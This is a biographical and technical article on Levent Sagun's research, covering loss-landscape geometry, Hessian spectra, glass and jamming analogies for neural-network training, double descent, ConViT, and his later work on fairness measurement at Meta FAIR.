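# Levent Sagun: from mathematics at NYU's Courant Institute to research scientist at Meta FAIR

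## Doctoral work on the geometry of neural-network training, 2011 to 2017

Levent Sagun is a mathematician and a research scientist at FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), the laboratory that Facebook, now Meta, founded in 2013 as Facebook AI Research. He joined in 2019 and works in Paris. His early papers are about the mathematics of how neural networks train, and his later ones are about fairness, measurement and the failures of large models. Most of the biographical facts are self-reported, from his CV and home page. His early papers confirm some of them. Their title pages list him at New York University (NYU), and one from 2016 acknowledges an internship at FAIR.

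Sagun studied mathematics and physics at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul from 2006 to 2011, with one term at Columbia University in New York, and graduated first in the Faculty of Arts and Sciences. He then earned a doctorate in mathematics at NYU's Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences (2011 to 2017). Gérard Ben Arous, a Courant mathematician who had helped to count the minima of spin-glass energy surfaces, advised his thesis, *Explorations on High Dimensional Landscapes: Spin Glasses and Deep Learning*. Léon Bottou of Facebook AI Research (FAIR) was co-adviser, and Sagun's CV also lists Yann LeCun, who held posts at both Courant and Facebook, as an academic adviser. In 2016 and 2017 Sagun worked at FAIR in New York as an intern and contractor, studying optimization and loss landscapes with Bottou.

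### Loss, curvature and spin glasses

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights. The loss L is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. For a network with M parameters, researchers picture the loss as height above an M-dimensional plain and call the surface the loss landscape. Gradient descent moves downhill on this surface by repeatedly computing the slope ∇L(w) at the current weights w and replacing w with w − γ∇L(w), where γ is a small step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from one example or a small batch, so each step takes less computation but is noisier.

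Descent slows where the slope is close to zero, which may be at the bottom of a valley, at a saddle with a way down in some direction, or on a plateau. The slope alone is not enough to tell these apart, but they can be distinguished using the Hessian, the M × M matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the landscape along M perpendicular directions. Where the slope is zero, a short step of length ε along a direction with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by about λε²/2. The loss therefore rises steeply along a direction with a large positive eigenvalue, falls along one with a negative eigenvalue, and stays nearly flat along one with an eigenvalue near zero. One would expect flat directions in an over-parametrized network, which has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data.

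The other half of the thesis title comes from physics. A spin glass is a model of a disordered magnet in which randomly chosen groups of atomic spins have their lowest energy when they align, and the other groups when they oppose each other. No arrangement of the spins can give every group its lowest energy at once, so the energy surface has a vast number of valleys.

### The floor

Sagun, Güney and colleagues (2014), in *Explorations on High Dimensional Landscapes*, asked where a descent comes to rest on such a surface and how good the resting point is. Ben Arous and LeCun were among the co-authors. Their spin glass has N continuous spins, with an interaction among every triple:

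H(w) = (1/N) Σ xᵢⱼₖ wᵢ wⱼ wₖ, where the squares of the N spins sum to N.

The couplings xᵢⱼₖ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and they determine the surface. Interactions between pairs would have made the problem too easy, because the energy would then be a quadratic form whose only critical points (points of zero slope) are the 2N eigenvectors of a random matrix. Three is the smallest number of interacting spins for which the number of critical points grows exponentially with N.

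The prediction came from earlier work by Ben Arous, Antonio Auffinger and Jiří Černý. They had shown that the expected number of local minima with energy below Nu grows like e^(NΘ(u)), and had worked out the function Θ exactly. Θ crosses zero at u = −1.657, which puts the ground state, the lowest energy, at about −1.657N. It then rises until u = −1.633 and stays level, so nearly all the local minima lie close to −1.633N. Sagun and his co-authors called this energy the floor. Minima below it are exponentially rare by comparison. They conjectured that a descent would get stuck first at the floor, which is only about 1.4 per cent above the ground state.

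To test this, they started from a random point, took gradient steps while keeping the point on the sphere, and stopped when the slope fell to the order of 10⁻⁵. They ran 5,000 descents for each size N. With few spins, the final energies varied widely and many runs got stuck at high energies, but with many spins, almost every run ended in a narrow band just above the predicted floor. A stochastic version, which used one randomly drawn part of the energy at each step, reached the same level.

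The physicists Leticia Cugliandolo and Jorge Kurchan predicted in 1993 that low-temperature dynamics would stall at this threshold. Sellke (2023) proved it in *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics*, showing that gradient motion with a little random noise added reaches an energy per spin of 2√((p−1)/p), up to sign, as the noise shrinks. For p = 3 interacting spins, this is 1.633. The theorem does not quite cover Sagun's simulation, because Sellke could not show that descent without noise reaches this energy in a time independent of N.

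In the same 2014 paper, Sagun and his co-authors looked for a floor in the loss of neural networks, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Nobody knows the lowest loss of a real network in advance, so they built a case where they did. They trained a "teacher" network with hidden layers of 500 and 300 units on half of the training images; it misclassified 211 of the 10,000 test images. They then relabelled the other half with the teacher's output probabilities and trained "student" networks of four sizes on those labels. Any student at least as large as the teacher has a perfect solution, which is to copy the teacher. It has a great many such solutions, since the hidden units can be reordered without changing the function.

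| Student's hidden layers | Training cost | Test errors in 10,000 (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.0183 | 326 |
| 250 and 150 | 0.0172 | 276 |
| 500 and 300 | 0.0170 | 265 |
| 1,200 and 1,200 | 0.0168 | 257 |

SGD found none of the perfect solutions. The training cost levelled off near 0.017 as the student networks grew larger, and Sagun and colleagues conjectured that this was the floor for those networks. The evidence is weaker than for the spin glass, where theory had predicted the value in advance. They could not tell whether the runs had become stuck at a critical point or were moving very slowly through a very flat region.

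In another MNIST experiment, plain gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) made almost the same progress on the training data. This was evidence against a popular explanation for SGD's success, that its noise helps it escape bad minima where plain descent gets stuck. SGD still made fewer errors on test images, 174 against 194 with the larger network and 256 against 299 with the smaller one.

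In the paper, Sagun and colleagues were cautious about the likeness between magnets and networks. They wrote that because the spins and the weights have different patterns of connection, "the two systems are not mathematically analogous". They proposed that both were cases of a more general phenomenon that nobody had yet found. Sagun tested the comparison again with physicists after his doctorate.

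### Two papers on the Hessian

The next papers directly studied curvature, which distinguishes a run that has reached the bottom of a valley from one that is crossing a plateau. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) computed the full Hessian of small networks. Large networks were impractical because the Hessian of a network with M parameters has M² entries. Their MNIST network with 10 hidden units had 7,960 parameters, and they trained it on 1,000 images.

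After training, most of the eigenvalues formed a bulk packed tightly around zero, while a few large positive outliers stood well apart. Adding hidden units made the bulk denser and left the outliers roughly where they were. In a toy problem with two round clouds of points in the plane, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), networks with between 18 and 434 parameters all showed two isolated eigenvalues. When the clouds were widened until they overlapped, those two eigenvalues grew by more than the random variation measured over some 5,000 starting points. Small negative eigenvalues also remained after training, and the slope was small but not zero, so strictly speaking the descent had not reached a minimum.

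Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, supplied an argument for this picture and more tests of it. They proposed that, for fixed data, extra parameters only enlarge the bulk, while for a fixed network a change of data only moves the outliers. The argument starts from the chain rule. Take a network with a single output fᵢ(w) on example i, and let ℓ be the loss on one example as a function of that output. The total loss is L(w) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(fᵢ(w)), where N now counts training examples. Differentiating once gives (1/N) Σ ℓ′(fᵢ) ∇fᵢ, and differentiating again gives two terms:

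∇²L = (1/N) Σ ℓ″(fᵢ) ∇fᵢ ∇fᵢᵀ + (1/N) Σ ℓ′(fᵢ) ∇²fᵢ.

The first term, often called the Gauss–Newton term, depends only on the slopes of the network's output. The second contains the output's curvature, weighted by ℓ′. For squared error, ℓ′ is proportional to the gap between output and answer, so the second term shrinks as the network fits its data. The second term also averages out if the ℓ′ values are uncorrelated with the curvatures ∇²fᵢ, an assumption the 2017 paper relied on.

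Suppose the second term is negligible. Each summand ∇fᵢ ∇fᵢᵀ in the first term is a matrix of rank one, with curvature only along the direction ∇fᵢ. The sum of N such matrices has rank at most N, so at least M − N of its M eigenvalues are zero. With M = 5,000 parameters and N = 1,000 examples, the first term can curve the landscape in at most 1,000 directions, and at least 4,000 eigenvalues are zero. Adding back a small second term shifts each eigenvalue by at most the largest absolute value of that term's eigenvalues, so these 4,000 stay near zero.

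The bound is weaker when the network has several outputs. With ten classes and the usual softmax loss, each example can add up to nine independent directions. For the 2016 MNIST network, that makes 9,000 possible directions against 7,960 parameters, so the bound doesn't guarantee any zero eigenvalues. Its Hessian was still highly singular, so the shortage of examples can't be the only reason the landscape is flat.

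The explanation for the outliers is looser. If examples of the same class push the output in similar directions, their rank-one matrices add up along those directions, and the sum should have about one large eigenvalue per class. Sagun, Evci and their co-authors tested this on artificial data with varying numbers of clusters, each its own class. The number of large eigenvalues often equalled the number of clusters, but a table in the paper's appendix includes cases where the two differ. The count also depends on where one draws the line between outliers and bulk.

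Flatness also bore on a practical dispute about batch size. Other researchers had reported that training with large batches ends in sharper minima and generalizes worse than training with small ones, which suggests that the two kinds of solution sit in separate valleys. Sagun, Evci and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, first with large batches and then, starting from the resulting solution, with small ones. They evaluated the loss along the straight line between the two solutions and found no barrier, which they interpreted as a sign that both belonged to one wide basin. The result is suggestive, but starting the second phase from the first phase's solution made a connection between the two more likely from the outset. The 2016 paper had covered the harder case of two networks with unrelated random starting points. The loss along the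 line between them also fell during training, though its profile was less flat.

### Larger networks and later explanations

Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, pointed out that these experiments covered networks with thousands of parameters, while the leading image classifiers had tens or hundreds of millions, so it was unclear whether the pattern would hold at that scale. A Hessian of that size is too large to write down, but multiplying it by a chosen vector takes only about as much computation as a few gradients, and the Lanczos algorithm can estimate the whole spectrum from a modest number of such products. Papyan applied this method to VGG11, an image network with 28 million parameters, on several datasets and found both the bulk and the outliers. The number of outliers was arguably equal to the number of classes.

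Papyan also estimated the two terms of the Hessian separately. The outliers came from the first term and vanished once Papyan subtracted the part built from the average gradients of the classes, which fits the idea that examples cluster by class. Most of the bulk's spread, however, came from the second term, which Papyan found "never negligible" beside the first and sometimes larger. This contradicted the assumption behind the M − N argument of Sagun and his co-authors, although the 2016 observation held at a scale thousands of times greater.

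The evidence for language models, which are larger still, remains patchy. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) estimated spectra for models of up to about 120 billion parameters. They approximated each Hessian–vector product by comparing gradients at two nearby points. On Pythia-160M, a small research model, isolated outliers appeared when the distance between the points was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but disappeared into a featureless spectrum when it was much smaller or larger. On OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, they found very large negative eigenvalues, meaning that the loss curved sharply downward in directions training had not followed. That estimate used ten Lanczos steps and short passages from a dataset whose role in the model's training is unknown, and they call it only indicative.

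In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) challenged the claim that the data alone govern the outliers. They analysed deep linear networks, which are products of L weight matrices and simple enough for exact proofs. They made the data perfectly balanced, so that no input direction mattered more than another. The non-zero eigenvalues still split into two clusters, and the upper cluster was L times larger than the lower one when all the weights started at a uniform scale. In simulations with two to seven layers, the ratio followed this prediction closely. Depth therefore sets the ratio between the clusters in this model, but the data still affect the number of large eigenvalues, which is r², where r is the rank of the mapping that the network has to learn. Real networks are not linear, and the proof also needs a special starting configuration.

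In October 2026 the mathematician Yossi Arjevani returned to Sagun's experiments with the overlapping clouds and the MNIST digits in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, which borrows its title from the 2016 paper. Arjevani (2026) argues that rank counting cannot be the main reason for the bulk. The bulk persists when examples far outnumber parameters, where M − N is negative, and even when the exact average over the whole data distribution replaces the sample average.

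Arjevani instead explains the eigenvalues through symmetry. A slightly altered version of the trained network, for instance one without the final bias terms, has a Hessian that stays the same under a group of transformations. This invariance makes some eigenvalues equal, much as the symmetry of an atom gives several electron states the same energy. It also makes many eigenvalues exactly zero. Restoring the original network breaks the symmetry slightly, and the equal eigenvalues separate into the clusters seen in experiments. In the problem with two clouds, the altered network has three pairs of equal non-zero eigenvalues, and the top pair splits into the two isolated eigenvalues that Sagun and colleagues saw in 2016. With k clouds, one eigenvalue that occurs k − 1 times splits into k − 1 separate outliers, which explains why the number of outliers grows with the number of classes.

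Arjevani analyzes three-layer networks in detail and gives only sketches for convolutional networks and transformers. But in a regression problem with one output and no classes, Arjevani finds outliers whose number grows with the input dimension, which suggests that the link between outliers and classes is a special case.

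## Postdoctoral physics and deep-learning theory, 2017 to 2022

After his doctorate, Sagun held two postdoctoral positions in the Simons Collaboration on Cracking the Glass Problem, a group of theorists who study the physics of glass with funding from the Simons Foundation. From 2017 to 2018 he worked with Giulio Biroli at the École Normale Supérieure (ENS) in Paris and at CEA Saclay, a research centre outside the city. From 2018 to 2019 he worked with Matthieu Wyart at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland. In 2019 he joined FAIR in Paris, where he and Biroli continued to collaborate, writing papers with the doctoral student Stéphane d'Ascoli.

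A glass is a liquid that stopped flowing before its molecules could settle into a crystal, leaving them stuck in one of a vast number of disordered arrangements. Physicists have developed tools for measuring how such a system slows down and where it gets stuck. Training a neural network looks like the same kind of problem. The loss corresponds to the energy, the weights to the moving parts, and the training data to the fixed randomness of the material. Starting SGD from random weights resembles a quench, a sudden cooling from high temperature. The physicists wanted to know why large networks routinely reach perfect accuracy on their training data, when glassy systems stay stuck for a long time after a quench.

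### Do networks train like glasses?

In *Comparing Dynamics* (2018), Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues applied the physicists' measurements to four networks. The simplest had one hidden layer of 10,000 units and resembled a design for which other researchers had ruled out bad local minima. The others were a fully connected network with about 90,000 weights, a small convolutional network with about 60,000, and ResNet18, an image classifier with about 20 million. They trained the networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100, usually continuing long after training accuracy was perfect.

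Training went through three stages. At first the loss barely moved. It then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and once it was close to zero, the decline slowed sharply. To see what the weights were doing in each stage, the team measured their mean-square displacement:

Δ(s, t) = (1/M) Σ (wᵢ(s + t) − wᵢ(s))²,

where M is the number of weights, s is the number of steps already taken and t is the number of further steps. In a system that has reached a steady state, Δ depends only on t. In a glass it also depends on s, because the longer the glass has existed, the more slowly it moves. Physicists call this ageing.

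The networks aged during the second stage, while the loss was falling, and stopped ageing in the third. After the team divided Δ by the strength of the gradient noise, which changes during training, the curves for different values of s coincided and had the shape of diffusion. The weights were drifting randomly along the bottom of the landscape. This evidence is weaker for the deepest networks, because the ResNet18 runs were too short to show the third stage fully and the curves matched less well for still deeper models.

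The glass in the comparison was the three-spin model from Sagun's 2014 paper. It ages too, but its energy levels off at the floor, and a system with as many spins as these networks have weights would take exponentially long to get below it. Its displacement curves also have a plateau, which shows that the system is stuck in one local minimum. The networks' curves had no plateau, and their loss fell to its lowest possible value.

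Baity-Jesi and colleagues argued that the networks slowed down because more and more directions became flat, as in Sagun's Hessian papers, rather than because they had to climb over barriers. Even the network with 10,000 hidden units aged, although it supposedly had no barriers to climb. When the team cut that network's hidden layer to 10 units and trained it on CIFAR-10, the loss levelled off above zero and the displacement curves looked like those of a glass. They conjectured that a phase transition separates an easy phase, where a network has more parameters than it needs, from a hard phase, where it has too few.

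This considerably narrowed the spin-glass analogy. A floor where descent gets stuck could still describe networks too small for their data, but not the large networks people used in practice. The evidence for glassy behaviour in small networks was also limited to a single architecture.

Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, tested the comparison again with about ten thousand networks of 4,830 to 34,522 weights. They replaced the noise of SGD, which varies during training, with steady thermal noise at a chosen temperature. Relaxation times did not diverge at any temperature above zero, whereas in a true glass they would. Even in under-parametrized networks, the displacement curves showed no caging, the temporary arrest that produces a plateau. Those networks aged at low temperature, but over-parametrized ones never did. The lack of aging in over-parametrized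 networks fits the drift that Sagun and his co-authors had seen at the bottom of the landscape, because Kerr Winter and Janssen began measuring only after an initial period of training. But their under-parametrized networks were less like glasses than expected from the 10-unit test.

Researchers disagreed about the distribution of the noise in SGD. Most theories treated it as Gaussian, which means very large steps almost never occur. In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) argued that it has heavy tails, with the density of a noise value x falling off only as 1/|x|^(α+1) for α below 2, which makes the variance infinite. Occasional jumps would then carry the weights out of narrow valleys, however deep, which would explain why SGD seems to settle in wide ones. They found heavy tails in every setting they tried,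 but they assumed that all coordinates of the noise share one value of α. Zeke Xie and colleagues objected to this assumption in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, because Gaussian noise whose size varies between parameters can look heavy-tailed when pooled. In *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, Abhishek Panigrahi and colleagues found that the noise was close to Gaussian early in training for batches of 256 or more.

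### Jamming and double descent

At EPFL, Sagun and his colleagues looked for the conjectured phase transition in another part of glass physics. The jamming transition occurs in systems of particles that repel one another only when they overlap. At low density the particles all fit without overlapping, and the energy is zero. Above a critical density some must overlap, so the energy becomes positive and the packing turns rigid.

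Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, found the same mathematical form in a network that sorts N examples into two classes. Let yᵢ = ±1 be the label of example i, let f(xᵢ) be the network's output, and define the shortfall hᵢ = 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ). The quadratic hinge loss is

L = (1/N) Σ ½ max(0, hᵢ)².

An example that the network classifies correctly with enough margin has hᵢ ≤ 0 and adds nothing to the loss, like two particles that do not touch. An unsatisfied example, with hᵢ > 0, corresponds to an overlapping pair. Density corresponds to N/M, the number of examples per parameter.

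The analogy also gave a reason why large networks do not get stuck in bad minima. At a minimum of a smooth landscape, the loss cannot curve downward in any direction. The Hessian again has two terms. The first contains one rank-one matrix for each unsatisfied example, so with K unsatisfied examples it curves upward in at most K directions. The second curves downward in some fraction c of the M directions. The first term must offset this downward curvature in every such direction, so K ≥ cM. Since K cannot exceed the number of examples, N, a minimum with positive loss requires N ≥ cM, and a network with more than N/c parameters has no such minimum.

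For the common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, c is about 1/2. However, the kinks in the ReLU function can hold the weights in place along up to another quarter of the directions, which weakens the bound to M > 4N. The argument is not a proof because it assumes that c does not shrink to zero in large networks, which Geiger, Spigler and colleagues supported only with measurements and a heuristic calculation.

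The bound was very conservative. For a network with about 8,000 parameters, it guarantees a perfect fit to 2,000 examples. In experiments with random inputs and labels, networks of this size reached zero loss with up to 2.8 examples per parameter, or about 22,400 examples, and failed above 2.9. At the transition, the number of unsatisfied examples jumped from zero to about 0.75 per parameter. Spheres jam with one contact per degree of freedom and ellipses with fewer, so the team concluded that networks jam like ellipses. With only 0.75 constraints per parameter, about a quarter of the directions remain flat at the transition. Networks with two, three and five layers behaved similarly.

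Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) next studied how this transition affects performance on new data, in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*. They trained networks of many sizes to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. As the networks grew, the test error fell, rose to a sharp peak at the jamming transition, and then slowly fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Classical statistics predicts the first fall and the rise, which occurs as a model begins to fit accidents of its training set, but not the second fall. The peak disappeared when they took the lowest test error reached during each run, as if they had stopped training at the best moment, so overfitting was severe only near the transition.

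Spigler and colleagues credited Madhu Advani and Andrew Saxe with an earlier observation of such a peak in a two-layer network, and Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported the effect in other models within months. The jamming papers added an account of where the peak falls. It need not fall where the number of parameters equals the number of examples, although some earlier studies had assumed it did. On the odd-or-even task, Kerr Winter and Janssen later put the transition at about 0.18 parameters per image, or roughly 10,800 parameters for 60,000 digits. Real images have structure that makes them much easier to fit than random labels.

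Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, explained both the peak and the second descent. Let M be the number of parameters and M* its value at the transition. A network just above M* can classify every training example correctly, but only by a margin that is tiny compared with the size of its outputs. Because the hinge loss penalizes any margin below a fixed value, training scales up the outputs until the margin reaches that value. They argued that the size of the outputs grows as 1/(M − M*) as M approaches M* from above. Small differences in the random starting weights then lead to very different predictions, and the test error rises sharply.

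Far above M*, the differences between networks with different starting weights shrink as M^(−1/4). These differences add test error in proportion to their square, so the added error shrinks as M^(−1/2). A network with 16 times as many parameters has half the random variation and a quarter of the added error. If this is why large networks do better, averaging the outputs of several smaller networks should bring most of the gain. In the MNIST experiments, the average of 20 networks had almost constant test error everywhere above M*. On CIFAR-10, single convolutional networks just beyond the transition classified 67 to 72 per cent of test images correctly, and the widest single networks reached about 77.5 per cent. Averaging 20 networks of intermediate size gave about 80.7 per cent. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues therefore recommended averaging several medium-sized networks instead of training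 one very large one. They noted that this needed testing on more architectures and that their scaling arguments were not proofs.

### Two causes for two peaks

Researchers had known for decades about a similar peak in linear regression, which appears when the number of examples N equals the number of input variables D. They often treated it as the same phenomenon as the peak in neural networks. In *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* (2020), Sagun, by then at FAIR, showed with d'Ascoli and Biroli that the two peaks have different causes and can occur together. The three researchers kept the model fixed and varied the amount of data.

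Their main model is a two-layer network. Its first layer is random and fixed, and turns D inputs into M features. Training adjusts only the M weights that combine these features. The target is a linear function of the inputs plus random noise. With D = 100 and M = 1,000, the test error can peak at 100 training examples and again at 1,000. Over part of the range between these peaks, adding data increases the test error.

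The peak at N = D is easiest to understand in ordinary regression. With 100 examples and 100 unknown coefficients, generally only one solution fits every example, noise included, and it often needs enormous coefficients. With fewer examples, there are many exact solutions, and with more, the noise averages out. A network's activation function, which makes its features nonlinear, can be split into a linear part and a remainder that acts like extra noise. The linear part has only D independent directions, so it produces a peak at N = D, but the remainder dampens it. At N = M, the full set of features is just large enough to fit the data exactly. Some combinations of features then hardly vary across the examples, and fitting the data requires huge weights on them.

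| | Peak at N = D | Peak at N = M |
|---|---|---|
| Examples at the peak, if D = 100 and M = 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cause | Fitting the noise in the labels | Sensitivity to label noise and to the random first layer |
| With noise-free labels | Disappears | Remains |
| Penalizing large weights or averaging several models | Little effect | Shrinks the peak |
| During gradient descent | Forms early | Forms late |

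The last row comes from experiments with fully trained three-layer networks, which showed the same two peaks. Both peaks appear together only under fairly special conditions. In the random-feature model with the nearly linear tanh activation, d'Ascoli and colleagues saw both when the noise had five times the variance of the signal, but only the peak at N = M when the noise had half the signal's variance. The name also slightly overstates the number of descents, since in most cases the error does not fall before the first peak. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, a broad region of overfitting replaced the sharp peak at N = D, and the number of examples at the other peak grew more slowly than M. The paper is therefore more convincing in separating two causes of overfitting than in predicting where a practical model will overfit.

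### Attention layers that start as convolutions

Sagun, d'Ascoli and Biroli later studied a network's starting point rather than its size. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so each unit receives input from only a small area and the same weights apply everywhere. These constraints help the network learn from few images but may hold it back when data are plentiful. In 2019 the three researchers and Joan Bruna had given a fully connected network the weights of a convolutional one, then trained it without the constraints. It did much better than the same network with ordinary random starting weights. When they started from a partly trained convolutional network, the fully connected network outperformed it.

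d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, applied the idea to vision transformers. These models cut an image into patches and use self-attention, in which each patch draws information from all the others in proportion to learned attention weights. Several attention heads do this in parallel. In ConViT, the weight that patch i gives to patch j within one head is

Aᵢⱼ = (1 − g) · contentᵢⱼ + g · positionᵢⱼ, where g = 1/(1 + e^(−λ)).

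The content term depends on what the two patches contain, and the position term only on where they lie relative to each other. At the start of training, the position term makes each head concentrate on one nearby patch. Nine heads can then cover the nine positions of a 3 × 3 filter, so the layer behaves much like a convolution. The gate λ starts at 1, which gives position about 73 per cent of the weight and content 27 per cent. Training adjusts λ separately for each head, so a head can shift weight towards content if attending to more distant patches improves the result.

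Adding the two scores before converting them into attention weights, without a separate gate, let the strong positional scores overwhelm the content scores. That model improved quickly in early training but ended up worse. With the gate, the team could use the new layers in the first 10 of the model's 12 blocks and keep ordinary self-attention in the last two.

In 2021 ConViT outperformed DeiT, a carefully tuned vision transformer, at similar sizes on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It also outperformed DeiT when d'Ascoli and colleagues trained both models on only a fraction of the images in each class. They kept DeiT's original training settings, so ConViT's advantage did not come from better tuning.

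## The turn to fairness and measurement at FAIR, 2020 to 2025

Sagun moved from deep-learning theory to fairness over several years. In 2017 he co-wrote a paper on unequal treatment in US asylum courts. In 2020 he began co-organizing a seminar series at FAIR called Society and Responsible AI (SRAI), and in 2022 he published his first papers on fairness in machine learning. On his CV, the list of theory papers ends in 2022 and the list on fairness and measurement begins that year. But he kept doing theory, and ML Anthology, an index of conference papers, lists a 2022 workshop paper on over-parametrized linear regression and a 2025 paper with Biroli on feature learning. Sagun gives no reason for the change in his CV or on his home page.

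According to his CV, Sagun led the effort to establish SRAI as a research area within FAIR and served as its area lead and research science manager for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The CV doesn't give dates for these roles. His manager was Maximilian Nickel, a FAIR research director and co-author. Adina Williams, a senior research scientist at FAIR, worked with him on several papers about language and speech. Sagun's home page lists Samuel Bell as an intern in 2021 and a postdoc from 2022 to 2023, and Arjun Subramonian, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, as an intern in 2022 and 2024.

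SRAI was separate from Meta's Responsible AI organization, which belonged to the company's central AI group. Meta broke up that group in June 2022 (Meta, 2022). Responsible AI joined the Social Impact team, while FAIR moved to Reality Labs Research with its mission unchanged. The news site The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had disbanded the Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI. SRAI's fate is less clear. The CV describes Sagun's management roles in the past tense but lists the seminar series as ongoing.

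### Predicting asylum decisions

Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017), in *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, tested how well a computer could predict an asylum decision on the day the case opened, before the judge had heard any evidence. They applied a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to 602,500 records from US immigration courts. With only the judge's identity as input, the model was right 71 per cent of the time. Adding the applicant's nationality raised accuracy to 76 per cent, and adding everything else known when the case opened raised it to 82 per cent.

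These figures are less impressive than they look. Judges granted asylum in only 35 per cent of cases, so anyone who always guessed "denied" would be right 65 per cent of the time. The judge's identity also reveals the court's location, and grant rates ranged from 23 per cent in Florida to 51 per cent in New York. Comparing judges within one court gives stronger evidence. TRAC's *Asylum Decisions Depend on Judge Assigned* (2017) did this for San Francisco and Newark, where the chance of asylum in the fiscal years 2012 to 2017 ranged from 3 to 90 per cent depending on the judge.

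Dunn, Sagun and their co-authors also found that the most predictable judges held fewer hearings before deciding, which they saw as a possible sign of snap or predetermined judgments. They acknowledged that some of the predictability was mechanical, since a judge who nearly always refuses is easy to predict. This project used an algorithm to examine human decisions, but in the papers from 2022 onwards Sagun examined the algorithms themselves.

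### Three indicators for image models

Many image-recognition systems start from a feature extractor, a large network that turns each picture into a list of numbers. Developers download one and adapt it to their own task, so any bias in it can spread to uses its makers never foresaw. Sagun co-authored *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022), which proposed three standard fairness checks for these networks.

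| Indicator | Images | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful labels | 2,982 faces from Casual Conversations; 43,523 pictures of people from OpenImages MIAP | How often the model's top five labels for a person include "prison" or an animal such as an ape or a pig |
| Geography | About 16,000 photographs of household objects from 289 homes in 54 countries (Dollar Street) | How often the right object is among the top five labels, by income and region |
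| Similarity search | Faces from Casual Conversations, matched against 24,108 faces from UTK Faces | How many of the closest matches have the same recorded gender as the query |

The similarity search let the team look for gender disparities without building a gender classifier, which they considered ethically questionable. For the geography indicator, they first averaged the results within each home because photographs from one home tend to look alike.

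They compared versions of one network with about 700 million parameters. One version was trained using the labels on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, and another using the hashtags on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. Two were self-supervised, meaning they were trained on pictures without labels, one on ImageNet and the other on a billion random Instagram pictures.

SEER, the self-supervised model trained on Instagram, did best on two of the three indicators. In the similarity search, the standard ImageNet model's precision was 25 percentage points lower for women than for men. SEER's precision was about 95 per cent for men of either skin tone and for lighter-skinned women, but about 10 points lower for darker-skinned women. On Dollar Street, SEER did best in every income group and region, with the largest relative improvement for the poorest homes. Gaps of about 25 points remained between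 rich and poor homes, and of about 20 points between Europe and Africa.

The results for harmful labels were mixed. Self-supervised models produced the fewest harmful labels on Casual Conversations, but the Instagram-trained models were among the worst on the more varied OpenImages pictures. The paper's summary is therefore too favourable in crediting self-supervised training with the lowest rate of harmful labels. Goyal and colleagues also tested only one trained network per setting, so they could not tell how much the results depended on the random start. The audit was also not independent, because Goyal was first author of the paper that introduced SEER.

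### Fair under what examples?

Goyal, Sagun and their co-authors warned that people might mistake a fixed set of indicators for a definition of fairness. A few months later, Sagun helped develop an alternative with Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022). In *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, they argued that researchers spent too much effort choosing a formula and too little choosing the examples to apply it to.

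Their main example is COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the program met a different criterion, under which a given score implies the same risk in every group. The data came from one county in Florida, and a program that satisfied either criterion there might fail it in another state. Lopez-Paz and his co-authors wanted every claim of fairness to come with the question "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?"

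They proposed that anyone with an interest in a system, including activists, journalists and affected individuals, should collect a "stress test", a set of real examples with a required score. A system is fair with respect to a collection of tests if it passes all of them. A test can consist of a single example, so that one intolerable mistake, such as labeling a person as an animal, is not hidden by an average. Keeping some tests secret from the developer would make it harder to train a model just to pass them.

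The signatures in the title are meant to stop a company from quietly replacing its model after a complaint. The company computes a digital fingerprint of the model and derives a private and a public key from it. It signs each prediction with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. But a company could derive the keys from one model and make its predictions with another, so the scheme still needs independent experts who can inspect the model and reproduce its predictions.

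The proposal does not settle who chooses the tests. Adding a test can only make the standard harder to meet, so whoever decides which tests count has great influence over the verdict. Two groups could also submit the same example with opposite answers, and then no system could pass both tests. Lopez-Paz and colleagues expected conflicts and deliberately gave no rule for combining results into one score, because they thought a single score would cut short the discussion between stakeholders. They suggested oaths in court as a safeguard against fake tests. They also conceded that outsiders often cannot query a system, such as one a bank uses to decide on loans, and that new laws might be needed.

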